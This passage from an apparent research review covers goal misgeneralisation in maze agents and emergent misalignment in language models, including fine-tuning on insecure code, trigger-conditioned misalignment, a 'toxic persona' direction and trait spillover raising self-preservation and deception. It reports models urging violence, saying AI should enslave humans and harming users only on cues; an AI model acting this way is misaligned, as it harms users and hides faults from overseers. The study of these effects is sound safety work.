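The theorem shows only that goal misgeneralisation is possible. The perfect agent is also acceptable, and whether training produces it or a misgeneralising agent depends on inductive bias, which the theorem does not account for. The theorem therefore cannot be used to determine how many distinguishing levels a particular agent needs.

### Training against the worst mixture of levels

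The alternative, called minimax regret, is to choose the policy with the lowest maximum regret. In training, the agent competes with an adversary, a program that selects levels on which the agent's regret is high. The adversary can do this without being given the proxy goal. An agent that goes to the corner instead of the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary selects more of those levels. Against the proxy agent in the table, it would select only these levels, and the agent's average would drop from 0.99 to 0.

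According to the second theorem, a policy whose highest regret is within ε of the lowest achievable is also within ε of the best average reward in deployment, whatever the mixture of levels. An agent that can see which level it is in could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable regret is zero. The trained agent's regret is therefore at most ε on every mixture, including the one in deployment. This guarantee does not depend on the share α. If the adversary finds only mixtures whose regret is within 0.05 of the worst, the guarantee weakens by 0.05.

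An adversary that looked for low rewards instead of high regret would not work. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in the cheese maze, and for most training mixtures, about 80% of the levels the adversary stored were impossible to solve, compared with 18% of ordinary levels. The agents rarely earned any reward to learn from, and they did badly even on ordinary levels. Looking for high regret avoids this problem because regret is zero in an unsolvable level.

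The guarantee is weaker if the agent can't see everything relevant. Suppose some levels hide the cheese behind one of two identical doors and allow only one try. Any agent then has a regret of at least 0.5 on an even mixture of these levels, so an adversary that maximises regret will choose that mixture over a distinguishing level where the regret is 0.4. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) showed in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that learning can stagnate when the adversary keeps choosing levels on which the agent cannot improve. Their refined method continues to improve the agent on the other levels.

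### Three mazes and three ways to choose levels

To test the theory, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three environments on a 13 × 13 grid, modelled on the games of Langosco and colleagues. They varied α from 0.001% to 10% and tried 0% and 100%. The last column of the table gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels needed to avoid goal misgeneralisation with random sampling.

| Environment | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
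|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | cheese in the top left corner | cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | cheese and dish in the same place | cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

In the second environment, the mouse earned a reward only for the cheese, but reaching either the cheese or the dish ended the episode. The third environment, like the original game, rewarded the agent only for opening chests.

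The researchers compared three training methods:

- Random sampling draws new levels from the training mixture throughout.
- Replay also draws levels from the mixture, but uses them only to estimate the agent's regret. It stores the 4,096 levels with the highest estimates and trains the agent on those.
- Replay with editing also makes altered copies of the stored levels, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and keeps the copies with high regret. In the main experiments, no edit could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

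Below the thresholds, agents trained by random sampling kept their skills but pursued the proxy.

A threshold of 10% is surprisingly high. Agents in the cheese mazes trained for 200 million steps, in episodes of at most 128 steps, so each agent went through at least 1.5 million episodes. When 1% of levels distinguished the goal from the proxy, an agent in Cheese in the Corner must have had well over 10,000 episodes in which going to the corner was wrong, and it still learned to go there.

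The thresholds also depend on how the inputs are encoded and how long training lasts. In Cheese on a Dish, the mouse received six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's, which made the dish easier to learn. With a single copy of each, all methods were fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. More copies of the dish's position made random sampling much more likely to fail but had little effect on the adversarial methods. Longer training helped a little. At α = 0.1%, random sampling gradually stopped producing the failure after 200 million steps, which fits the first theorem, since longer training should reduce ε. At lower shares, random sampling still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the adversarial methods did after 200 million.

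### Where the adversary helped

At α = 1%, both adversarial methods prevented the failure in Cheese in the Corner, and some versions worked at lower shares. The methods usually selected distinguishing levels far more often than these occurred in the mixture. Replay with editing was the most robust when given exact regrets, which the researchers computed from the best route through each maze. It then did well in all three environments at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. Estimating regret roughly doubled the training time.

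Replay can only store a level that has come up at least once, so both methods became weaker as distinguishing levels became rarer. With none in the mixture (α = 0), neither method could find any. Editing worked in that case only when the researchers included moving the cheese among the possible edits. In a test that moved the cheese to 122 different places in one maze, some agents failed when it was in certain squares.

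Regret can rarely be calculated exactly outside such simple mazes. The more realistic version estimated the best possible reward in a level as the highest the agent had ever earned there, and compared this with the agent's current average. In Keys and Chests, this estimate made replay with editing perform worse than random sampling.

In an invented example, a level has ten keys and three chests, and the mouse spends its time on keys and opens one chest on every attempt. Its best and average scores are both 1, so its estimated regret, the difference between them, is 0, although a better mouse could have opened all three chests. The estimate doesn't reflect this mistake because it is based only on the mouse's own attempts, and the mouse makes the mistake every time. In an ordinary level with three keys and ten chests, the mouse opens three chests at best and two on average, so its estimated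 regret is 1. The adversary therefore stores the ordinary level and fills its collection with edited copies of it.

### Newer estimates of regret

Researchers have kept working on this weakness, mostly to train more skilful agents. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues used mazes with a key and a locked door in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026). The agent could walk around the door in most random mazes and needed the key in only a few. Agents trained by replay with either of two standard estimates of regret did extremely badly on test mazes that required the key. One estimate favours levels where the agent does better than expected, but the agent usually does worse than expected on hard levels. The other resembles the estimate that failed in Keys and Chests and needs at least one very successful attempt.

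Their replacement score is roughly the highest reward that the critic predicted at any point along the agent's path, minus the reward the agent actually earned. If the critic's prediction rises from 0.3 to 0.8 and the agent then earns nothing, the score is about 0.8. This change improved replay considerably. When the mazes grew from 13 × 13 to 21 × 21 squares, however, useful levels became too rare to find by random sampling. A trained level generator did much better, although it took about four times as long to train.

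Mead and colleagues did not test for goal misgeneralisation, and their method could either help prevent it or fail to. A critic that predicts a reward in the corner would overestimate the reward when the cheese is elsewhere, so those levels should score highly. But the method gives a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved, in case it is unsolvable. If the mouse never reached the cheese in those levels, the method would leave them out of training even though the mouse needs them.

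Other work doesn't use the agent's record. *PACE* (2026) rates a level by how much a trial update on it would change the agent's parameters. *SPADE* (2026) applies the idea to language models, with one model designing tasks for another to solve. It estimates regret as how much a short hint improves the solver's score. If the solver scores 0.8 with the hint and 0.3 without it, the estimated regret is 0.5. A task that remains unsolved even with the hint gets a low estimate. Hints sometimes misled the smaller models, which made the estimate negative.

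### What the guarantee takes for granted

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that once the adversary has identified levels that distinguish the intended goal from its proxy, the agent can train in them. This is reasonable if a simulator can generate a very wide range of situations. But the second theorem covers only deployment levels that the adversary could also have chosen. Armstrong's objection that adding more wolf pictures merely enlarges the training data therefore applies here too. The adversary searches for gaps automatically, but only among situations that the designer's simulator can generate.

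They also assume that the reward is right in distinguishing levels, though they acknowledge that it may be wrong in such unusual cases. This could be the harder condition to meet. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training may cause goal misgeneralisation if it is ambiguous between goals. The paper considers an agent that has to label computer code accurately, when some of the code contains failures too subtle for a human evaluator to detect. An agent that labels code accurately and one that predicts what the evaluator will believe differ only on that code, where the evaluator cannot supply a correct reward. Finding more such examples would not help, because training on them with the evaluator's labels would reward the wrong agent.

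Regret also does not show whether a shortfall is harmful. Suppose the value would be 0.5 without any agent. An agent that achieves 0.6 where 1 was possible has a regret of 0.4, and so does one that achieves 0.2 where 0.6 was possible, but only the second has made matters worse. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) criticise theories that compare agents with the optimum for this reason, and propose comparing an agent's results with what would happen if nobody deployed it. To judge how serious a loss is, they also use the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences as a reference point.

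### Asking for help

If designers can't produce situations that separate the goal from its proxy before deployment, the agent may have to recognise them when they occur and ask an expert what to do. Trinh and colleagues tested this in CoinRun, using a second agent trained on levels with moved coins as the expert.

The researchers tested five measures of the agent's confidence in its next action on 1,000 levels. The agent asked for help when its confidence fell below a threshold based on its confidence in training. It did better with any of the five measures than with no help, even when it asked very rarely, and none was significantly better than the others. But the agent's confidence was no lower in the changed levels. With a threshold that 20% of its training steps would have fallen below, it asked for help in very nearly 20% of steps with the coin moved. A measure of confidence in the next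 action does not detect uncertainty about the goal, and an agent that has learned to go right has little reason to be less confident in that action when it passes a coin.

The researchers also tried an anomaly detector, a network trained to flag inputs unlike those in training. Applied to the screen image, it was barely better than the confidence measures, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. Applied to the agent's internal activity, it did about as well as asking for help at random moments, and its requests had no apparent connection with the coin. Random requests probably helped because many came early, before the agent had gone past the coin. Much better timing is possible in principle, since the two controllers trained on the changed levels got more reward by switching between the agent and the expert than the expert got alone.

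Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, extended the comparison to 23 methods in 19 environments, including games, grid mazes and simulated robot arms. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking for help at random again did surprisingly well. To choose a rule for when to ask without access to the expert, the researchers tested the rules on a weaker copy of the agent, trained on fewer levels, with the fully trained agent as the expert. In most environments, the rule chosen this way was almost as good as the one a test with the real expert would have chosen, though CoinRun was one of two notable exceptions. This method suits an agent that lacks skill, but it could not reveal a proxy goal, because the stand-in expert would have learned the same one.

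How often an agent must ask a mentor for help also depends on whether it can recover from mistakes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied agents whose mistakes can be irreparable. An agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances in each round, so one that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds. The paper proves that, in general, an agent must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. But if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that an agent could learn when mistakes are harmless, the agent can ask less and less often and its performance will still approach the mentor's.

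None of the CoinRun agents had practised asking. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports that language-model agents asked better questions and solved more new tasks after reinforcement learning on 120 tasks, with a reward for each well-judged question. A model trained only on database queries also asked better questions in software engineering, and vice versa. This suggests that knowing when to ask can carry over to unfamiliar work. But rewarding good questions requires training tasks for which someone already knows what the agent should ask.

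## Language models that generalise broadly from narrow fine-tuning

Language models can carry a habit of asking good questions over to unfamiliar work, and harmful habits can spread much further. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. *Nature* published the work in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

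### Insecure code and its controls

The training data were 6,000 requests for code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. Nobody in the examples asked for the flaw, and the answers did not mention it. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on these data.

They then asked open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would wish for. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, the fine-tuned model gave bad answers to unrelated questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Some of these answers recommended violence or said that AI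 should enslave humans.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets from the original study. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but users asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a course on security. Neither made the models broadly misaligned, so the effect depended on training with insecure code that users hadn't asked for.

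GPT-4o's share of misaligned answers also rose from 20% to 65% when the test questions resembled coding tasks. In another version of the experiment, models learned to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the request. They then gave misaligned answers to other questions only when the trigger was present, as Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) recount in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*.

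Fine-tuning on subjects other than code can produce the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight such subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers made the model misaligned, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. For example, when a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training also became misaligned, so the effect does not depend on fine-tuning undoing safety training.

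### How much the effect varies between models

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 questions and left out questions from the subject area of the training data. Their score for each behaviour is

(rate after fine-tuning − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

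If a model deceives in 60% of its answers before training and 80% afterwards, its score is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. The table gives averages over all the datasets.

| Model | All behaviours | Deception | Dangerous content | Change in ability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.172 | +1.0 |
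| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.083 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.105 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.088 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | +0.2 |

Model size does not explain the differences. Part of Ministral's high score may come from lost ability, since a less capable model also gives more false answers. Qwen3.8-27B may have been unaffected because the fine-tuning method did not change the components that pass information between tokens in 48 of its 64 layers.

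The original experiment does not transfer well to these models. On the eight questions that Betley and colleagues used, the eight models had a misalignment rate of 0.00 after fine-tuning on insecure code, although the larger test did detect a shift towards discrimination. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, and Wen and colleagues found that the result can also depend on the checkpoint.

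Small misalignment rates are hard to interpret. When Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored one set of answers with different judging models and rules, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on odd but harmless data. The judge counted 5.9% of its coherent answers as misaligned after training on unpopular tastes in art and music, and 4.5% after training on toilet-related themes. A rate of 5% after training on harmful data could therefore come from the data's oddness rather than its harmfulness. GPT-4o's 20% rate is harder to explain this way.

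### Old bird names

Fine-tuning on harmless data can have an equally broad effect. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to respond to requests for a bird species with names that were used in the time of the naturalist John James Audubon but no longer are. GPT-4.1 then behaved as if it were the 19th century in other contexts too. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of an answer that the United States has 38 states.

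That number was correct only from 1876 to 1889, decades after Audubon's death. The model had therefore learned roughly the right century for the names, but not their date. As with insecure code, the effect varied between models. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) notes that the original study found a much weaker effect in an open model and no significant effect in Qwen3-8B.

The training examples in both experiments fit a narrow rule and a broad one:

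| Request | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Name a bird (training) | old name | old name |
| How many US states are there? (test) | 50 | **38** |
| Complete this program (training) | insecure code | insecure code |
| How can I make money quickly? (test) | ordinary advice | **harmful advice** |

A person asked to describe the bird data would probably choose the narrow rule, "use old names for birds". But the data also fits a broader rule, "write as people did in the 19th century". Training only rewards the model for making the right answers more probable, and both rules do that.

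### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic attribute the broad rule to how language models learn. Pre-training text comes from all sorts of people and fictional characters, including fictional AIs. To predict it well, a model has to represent what these characters believe, want and tend to say. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, whose replies the user reads. According to the persona selection model, each training example is evidence about this character, so training on an answer makes the Assistant more like the kind of character who would have given it.

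An invented calculation shows how this could produce emergent misalignment. Suppose a model starts with three possible Assistants. One is careful, one is malicious, and one is careful except when writing code. The careful one puts an unrequested flaw into 1% of its programs, and the other two do so in 50%. Each insecure program then changes the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

| Assistant | Before training | After one program | After two | After three |
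|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 98.9% | 64.3% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Malicious | 1.0% | 32.5% | 87.8% | 90.8% |
| Careful except in code | 0.1% | 3.2% | 8.8% | 9.1% |

The malicious Assistant and the one that is careful except in code predict the insecure programs equally well, so the malicious one remains ten times as probable, as it was at the start, however many programs the data contain. A model trained on a lot of text about malicious people, and little about people who are kind except when programming, will favour the broad interpretation that the Assistant is malicious. If the user asks for the flaw, a careful Assistant would also write it, so the examples are no longer evidence against a careful Assistant. This matches the result of the control in which the user wanted the code for teaching.

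This account also explains some results that involve no bad behaviour. In an earlier experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a language model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model responded in German, although it had never trained on examples of Pangolin doing so. If training supplies evidence about a character, descriptions of the character can provide that evidence as well as examples of its behaviour can.

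Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. They think the strict version, in which fine-tuning only updates probabilities as in the table, is probably too strong. Hunter and colleagues found that two ways of training a model towards the same trait changed its other traits differently, which they also see as a challenge to the strict version.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, offer more direct evidence against a general change of character. For each of 822 prompts, they measured how far the original model's internal activity was from its average on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead instructed the original models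 to be evil, the answers were more harmful overall, but harmfulness was, on average, almost unrelated to distance.

They also changed the format of datasets while keeping the content, for example by rewriting medical advice as short programs or insecure code as advice. This roughly halved the misalignment rate on average. If fine-tuning had simply made the model evil, the format of the data should have mattered less.

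The correlation probably overstates how predictable a single answer is, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at similar distances. In three of the four datasets, open-ended prompts, which leave more room for a harmful answer, also tended to be closer to the training data. The exception was insecure code, where the correlation was also strong. The findings rule out a character that is equally malicious in every conversation, but not one that appears more readily in some than in others.

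### Directions in a network's activity

If fine-tuning strengthens a character that the model already represents, researchers should be able to find that character in the network. Wang and colleagues looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many components. Each component corresponds to a direction, a fixed pattern that can be present in the activity to varying degrees. The team trained the autoencoder on text from GPT-4o's pre-training, so its components reflect concepts from before any fine-tuning.

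The researchers picked the 1,000 components, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had increased most in the misaligned models. They then added each component's direction to the original GPT-4o's activity and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making the answers incoherent. The most effective one, which they named "toxic persona", responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. It was active in every misaligned model they examined. Some misaligned reasoning models also produced written reasoning that referred to another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

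This is good evidence that such a direction controls the behaviour in GPT-4o, because changing the direction changed the answers. The direction may not be the same for all models and data. Li and colleagues calculated a misalignment direction for each of several fine-tuned models and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the open model Olmo, the similarity was 0.77 between the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those from bad medical advice and insecure code.

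The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%. Several directions may make a model behave badly, and which of them fine-tuning strengthens seems to depend on the data's format as well as its content.

### Whether the broad solution is easier to learn

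A network could also favour the broad rule because training reaches it more easily, as Anna Soligo and colleagues argue in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). According to Dubiński and colleagues' summary of the paper, narrow and broad misalignment correspond to different directions in the network, and fine-tuning learns the broad one by default. Favouring the broad solution over an available narrow one is an inductive bias, like a classifier's tendency to rely on snow rather than the shape of a muzzle.

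Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules to find a solution that fitted the narrow data equally well but caused less misalignment elsewhere. They did not find a convincing one, though schedules they did not try might produce one.

Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers. A reward is only a number, so it carries much less information than a written answer, which contains many details that could convey a malicious attitude. They suggest that broad misalignment is therefore "easy to specify", perhaps because the network already represents it.

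This explanation is compatible with the persona selection model. Reusing a character from pre-training changes the model less than building an exception for code, so the character's high starting probability and the ease of the broad solution may be two descriptions of the same fact. Neither description lets us predict which models will generalise broadly. If the broad solution were always much easier, training on insecure code should have affected the eight open models more than it did.

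### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

Developers rarely train a model on bad data alone. A more realistic dataset has a small amount of bad data mixed with good data. Suppose the data in the invented calculation also include good answers to ordinary questions. The malicious Assistant gives a good answer half the time, and the Assistant that is careful except in code does so 99% of the time. Each good answer then roughly halves the odds in favour of the malicious Assistant, so four good answers change the odds from ten to one in its favour to about three to two against it.

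The mixed data fits an Assistant that is careful except in code, but it fits just as well an Assistant that is malicious on any topic whenever a conversation looks like programming. Only questions that have nothing to do with code but are worded like coding tasks can distinguish the two. Dubiński and colleagues tested models with such questions and found what they call conditional misalignment.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, misaligned answers to the usual questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. They then told the models to write their answers as a Python string. With 20% insecure code, the rates rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1, and with 90% they were 25.0% and 43.3%. With this instruction, even models trained on data with 5% insecure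 code showed some misalignment.

The cue can be a topic instead of a format. In another dataset, every recipe with fish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other recipe was safe. A GPT-4o model trained on a version where 20% of the recipes had fish gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions and did as well as the original model on a test of truthfulness. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, as were 4.3% of its answers to a question about making quick money in the maritime industry.

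GPT-4.1 models trained on the control data with a teaching purpose also looked safer than they were. They gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but the rate was 7.1% when the researchers added that the question was for a class and that the answer was for legitimate purposes. With the same additions, the rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%. Similar cues could also trigger misaligned answers after inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour acceptable.

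Further training on good data works better but can leave some misalignment behind. Wang and colleagues found that 200 good examples completely removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Dubiński and colleagues trained their models on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code. GPT-4o then gave almost no misaligned answers on the usual test. With the Python instruction, the rate fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that quick recoveries can be misleading. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

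A different approach prevents the model from using the broad solution while it trains. Casademunt and colleagues proposed this in 2025 as concept ablation fine-tuning. They first look for directions in the network that carry an unwanted concept, and then remove those directions from its activity throughout fine-tuning. If *h* is the activity and *v* is a direction of length 1, the network continues with

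*h* − (*h* · *v*) *v*

For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and *v* is (1, 0), this leaves (0, 4). Training can no longer lower the error by strengthening the removed concept, so it must fit the data another way. The method leaves the training data unchanged, which is useful when a developer needs the narrow skill. However, someone must find the right direction beforehand. The Olmo result, where removing the wrong direction tripled the misalignment rate, is a reason for caution, although Li and colleagues removed the direction after training, not during it.

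### Whether this is goal misgeneralisation

Some researchers describe emergent misalignment in terms of goals. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), for example, defines it as "coherent, goal-directed misbehavior". Shah and colleagues' purely behavioural definition of goal misgeneralisation could cover it. If the intended task is to write insecure code on request and remain helpful otherwise, the fine-tuned model is surely capable of it but gives fluent harmful advice instead. On this reading, "harm the user" is a proxy goal that fits the training data as well as the intended goal does.

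The reward in CoinRun was correct, whereas the insecure-code data trained the model to secretly harm the person it was supposed to help. A model that learns from this to harm people has arguably learned what it was trained to do, and the fault then lies in the specification. This objection does not apply to the bird names, because none of those training answers were harmful and the model still generalised from them in a way nobody asked for. But it is hard to say what goal a model would be pursuing when it gives the number of US states as 38. That case looks more like concept generalisation, with "the 19th century" as the concept.

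Answers to questions are also weak evidence of a goal. Gupta and colleagues point out that the same output can come from role-play, an ambiguous instruction, a habit learned in training or a genuine goal. Fine-tuning may also only weaken earlier restraints, although the GPT-4o version without safety training shows that this cannot be the whole explanation. If GPT-4o had acquired a stable goal of harming users, it would be odd for it to answer 80% of the questions acceptably, unless it was hiding the goal.

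The pattern of bad behaviour does not suggest one common goal either. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the original eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models' scores differed by more than 0.2 on at least one of the eight behaviours, most often deception.

Under the persona selection model, the Assistant can have goals in the way that a character in a novel does, but Marks and colleagues leave open whether the network has any of its own. This may make little difference to a user, because dangerous medical advice is just as harmful when it comes from a character. It would matter more for a system that acts over many steps. A model that only talks like a villain might give up at the first obstacle, while one with a goal would look for another way to achieve it. Asking a model what it would do as ruler of the world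 cannot distinguish these two cases. A better test would vary which action harms the user and check whether the model's choices change accordingly, similar to moving the cheese in the mouse experiment.

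## Measuring and predicting how trained traits spread in language models

Emergent misalignment surprised the researchers who discovered it, and so did the finding that training a model on old bird names made it behave as if it were the 19th century. Each discovery concerned one particular kind of dataset. In October and November 2026, three research groups published attempts to find more general patterns. Two of them trained models towards one trait after another, measured how the other traits changed and tried to predict the results, much as the maze researchers had done with agents' preferences. The third followed one trait at a time from the subject a model had trained on to other subjects.

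### Twenty-four traits and four ways to induce them

Hunter and colleagues chose 24 traits. Some are desirable, such as cooperation and caring about the user, and some are undesirable, such as spitefulness and power-seeking. Others are harder to classify, such as claiming to be sentient or being willing to take risks. Each trait had 50 training questions and at least 100 test questions. The language model GPT-5.6 Luna acted as a judge, first deciding whether an answer revealed anything about the trait and then scoring it from 0 to 100.

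The researchers induced each trait in four ways:

- A system prompt, which is an instruction placed before the conversation, told the model to show the trait.
- Eight example answers in the prompt demonstrated the trait.
- Fine-tuning trained the model on 50 such examples.
- Reinforcement learning used the judge's score for the trait as the reward.

They used three models: Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (before training as an assistant) and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. After each run, they scored the model on all 24 traits. The results for each combination of model and method form a spillover matrix, with a row for each trait they induced and a column for each trait they measured.

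Judge scores bunch up near 0 and 100, so the researchers stretched the ends of the scale. They converted each score *s* to

log [*q* / (1 − *q*)], where *q* = (*s* + 0.5) / 101

and averaged the results over the test questions. Spillover is the change in this average divided by the trait's standard deviation. A rise from 50 to 70 on every question adds 0.84 to the average, while a rise from 70 to 90 adds 1.32. If the standard deviation is 2, the spillovers are 0.42 and 0.66.

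A badly chosen question can create false spillover. For example, an answer about a risky investment might reveal overconfidence as well as a taste for risk. The researchers therefore scored every example answer on all the other traits and replaced questions that measured several of them.

The researchers excluded 24 of 240 runs because the model hardly moved towards the intended trait. In the remaining runs, the average change in the other traits was typically about a quarter of the change in the induced trait. Runs that induced their intended trait more strongly also tended to change the other traits more.

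### Which forecasts came closest

Hunter and colleagues compared several ways of predicting the spillover from fine-tuning. They scored each forecast by rank correlation, which is 1 if the forecast puts all the effects in the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the real one.

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for the same trait | 0.58 |
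| Average effect of fine-tuning the model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between human personality traits | 0.32 |
| The models' predictions about themselves | 0.24 |
| Spillover between the same two traits in reverse | 0.18 |

The best forecasts came from other experiments. The system prompt is especially useful because a developer could try it before fine-tuning anything.

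The third forecast in the table ignores which trait the researchers trained. To predict how training on cooperation changes power-seeking, it uses the average change in power-seeking after training on all the other traits. This forecast succeeds because much of the spillover happens whichever trait is trained, an effect that Hunter and colleagues call drift. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-9B tended to claim sentience more, refuse fewer harmful requests and show less care for the user.

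This drift closely matched the difference between Qwen3.5-9B and its base version, with a correlation of 0.88 across the traits. Fine-tuning on only 50 answers seems to undo part of the training that turned the base model into an assistant. Similarly, in an experiment on an earlier set of models, fine-tuning on any of 24 traits shifted the model's internal activity partly in one common direction, which accounted for about half the size of each shift. A researcher who finds that a dataset makes a model less safe therefore needs to compare its effect with that of a neutral dataset.

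Claude Opus 5.5 made its forecasts after reading the test questions and scoring rules, but without seeing any results. The researchers gave it different theories to work from, for example that fine-tuning changes the Assistant's character, or that it teaches only a style of writing. No theory clearly did better than letting Claude choose its own method. When asked only whether a trait would rise, fall or stay the same, Claude was right 64% of the time and the models themselves were right 60% of the time.

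Claude made the forecast from human personality by matching the traits to their nearest equivalents in psychology and estimating how strongly those go together in people. The forecast predicted changes in narcissism and power-seeking fairly well, but failed for self-preservation, where the correlation was −0.14. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona selection model, which treats fine-tuning as evidence about the Assistant's character, gets the general direction right but explains only part of the spillover.

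### Harmless traits with harmful side effects

Training a model to be cooperative made it more willing to help users harm, sabotage or retaliate against someone. This willingness rose by 0.84 on average across the three models, and punitiveness rose by 0.62. Agreeableness and caring about the user each fell by 0.52. In people, cooperativeness is associated with less of the first two traits and more of the last two, so the forecast based on human personality was wrong about the direction of all four changes.

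The first effect may arise partly because a model that has learned to go along with people also goes along with requests to hurt someone, but drift could account for a good part of it. In Qwen3.5-9B, the average fine-tuning run raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.56 and reduced caring about the user by 0.99. Cooperation training itself may therefore have added less harm than the figures suggest.

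Training models to claim sentience had the largest effect of this kind, raising self-preservation by 1.10. Training on rule-based ethics raised self-preservation by 0.57, and training on virtue ethics raised spitefulness by 0.56.

Spillover often went in only one direction. Training towards honesty and humility reduced narcissism by 0.59, almost exactly as the human data predicted, but training towards narcissism reduced honesty and humility by only 0.08. For fine-tuning, the correlation between the two directions was 0.18, so training a model to seek power and seeing which good traits decline would rarely show developers which traits to train to make another model seek power less. This test might work better for reinforcement learning, where the correlation was 0.56.

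### Predicting spread from a model's internal activity

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. The values include avoiding a preachy tone, giving honest feedback on creative work and presenting the strongest case for several views. The researchers trained four open models from the OLMo 3 and Qwen3 families on one value at a time. They fine-tuned the models on 5,000 answers that showed the value and, separately, used direct preference optimisation on 4,000 pairs of answers to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely. Public data contained enough suitable pairs for only 49 of the values.

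They then tested every model on 11,188 scenarios in which two values called for different actions. In one, a gardener demands a plain yes or no about pruning roses before a frost, so a direct answer competes with caution. Suppose a model acts on a value at a rate of *a* before training on another value and *a*′ afterwards. The spillover is

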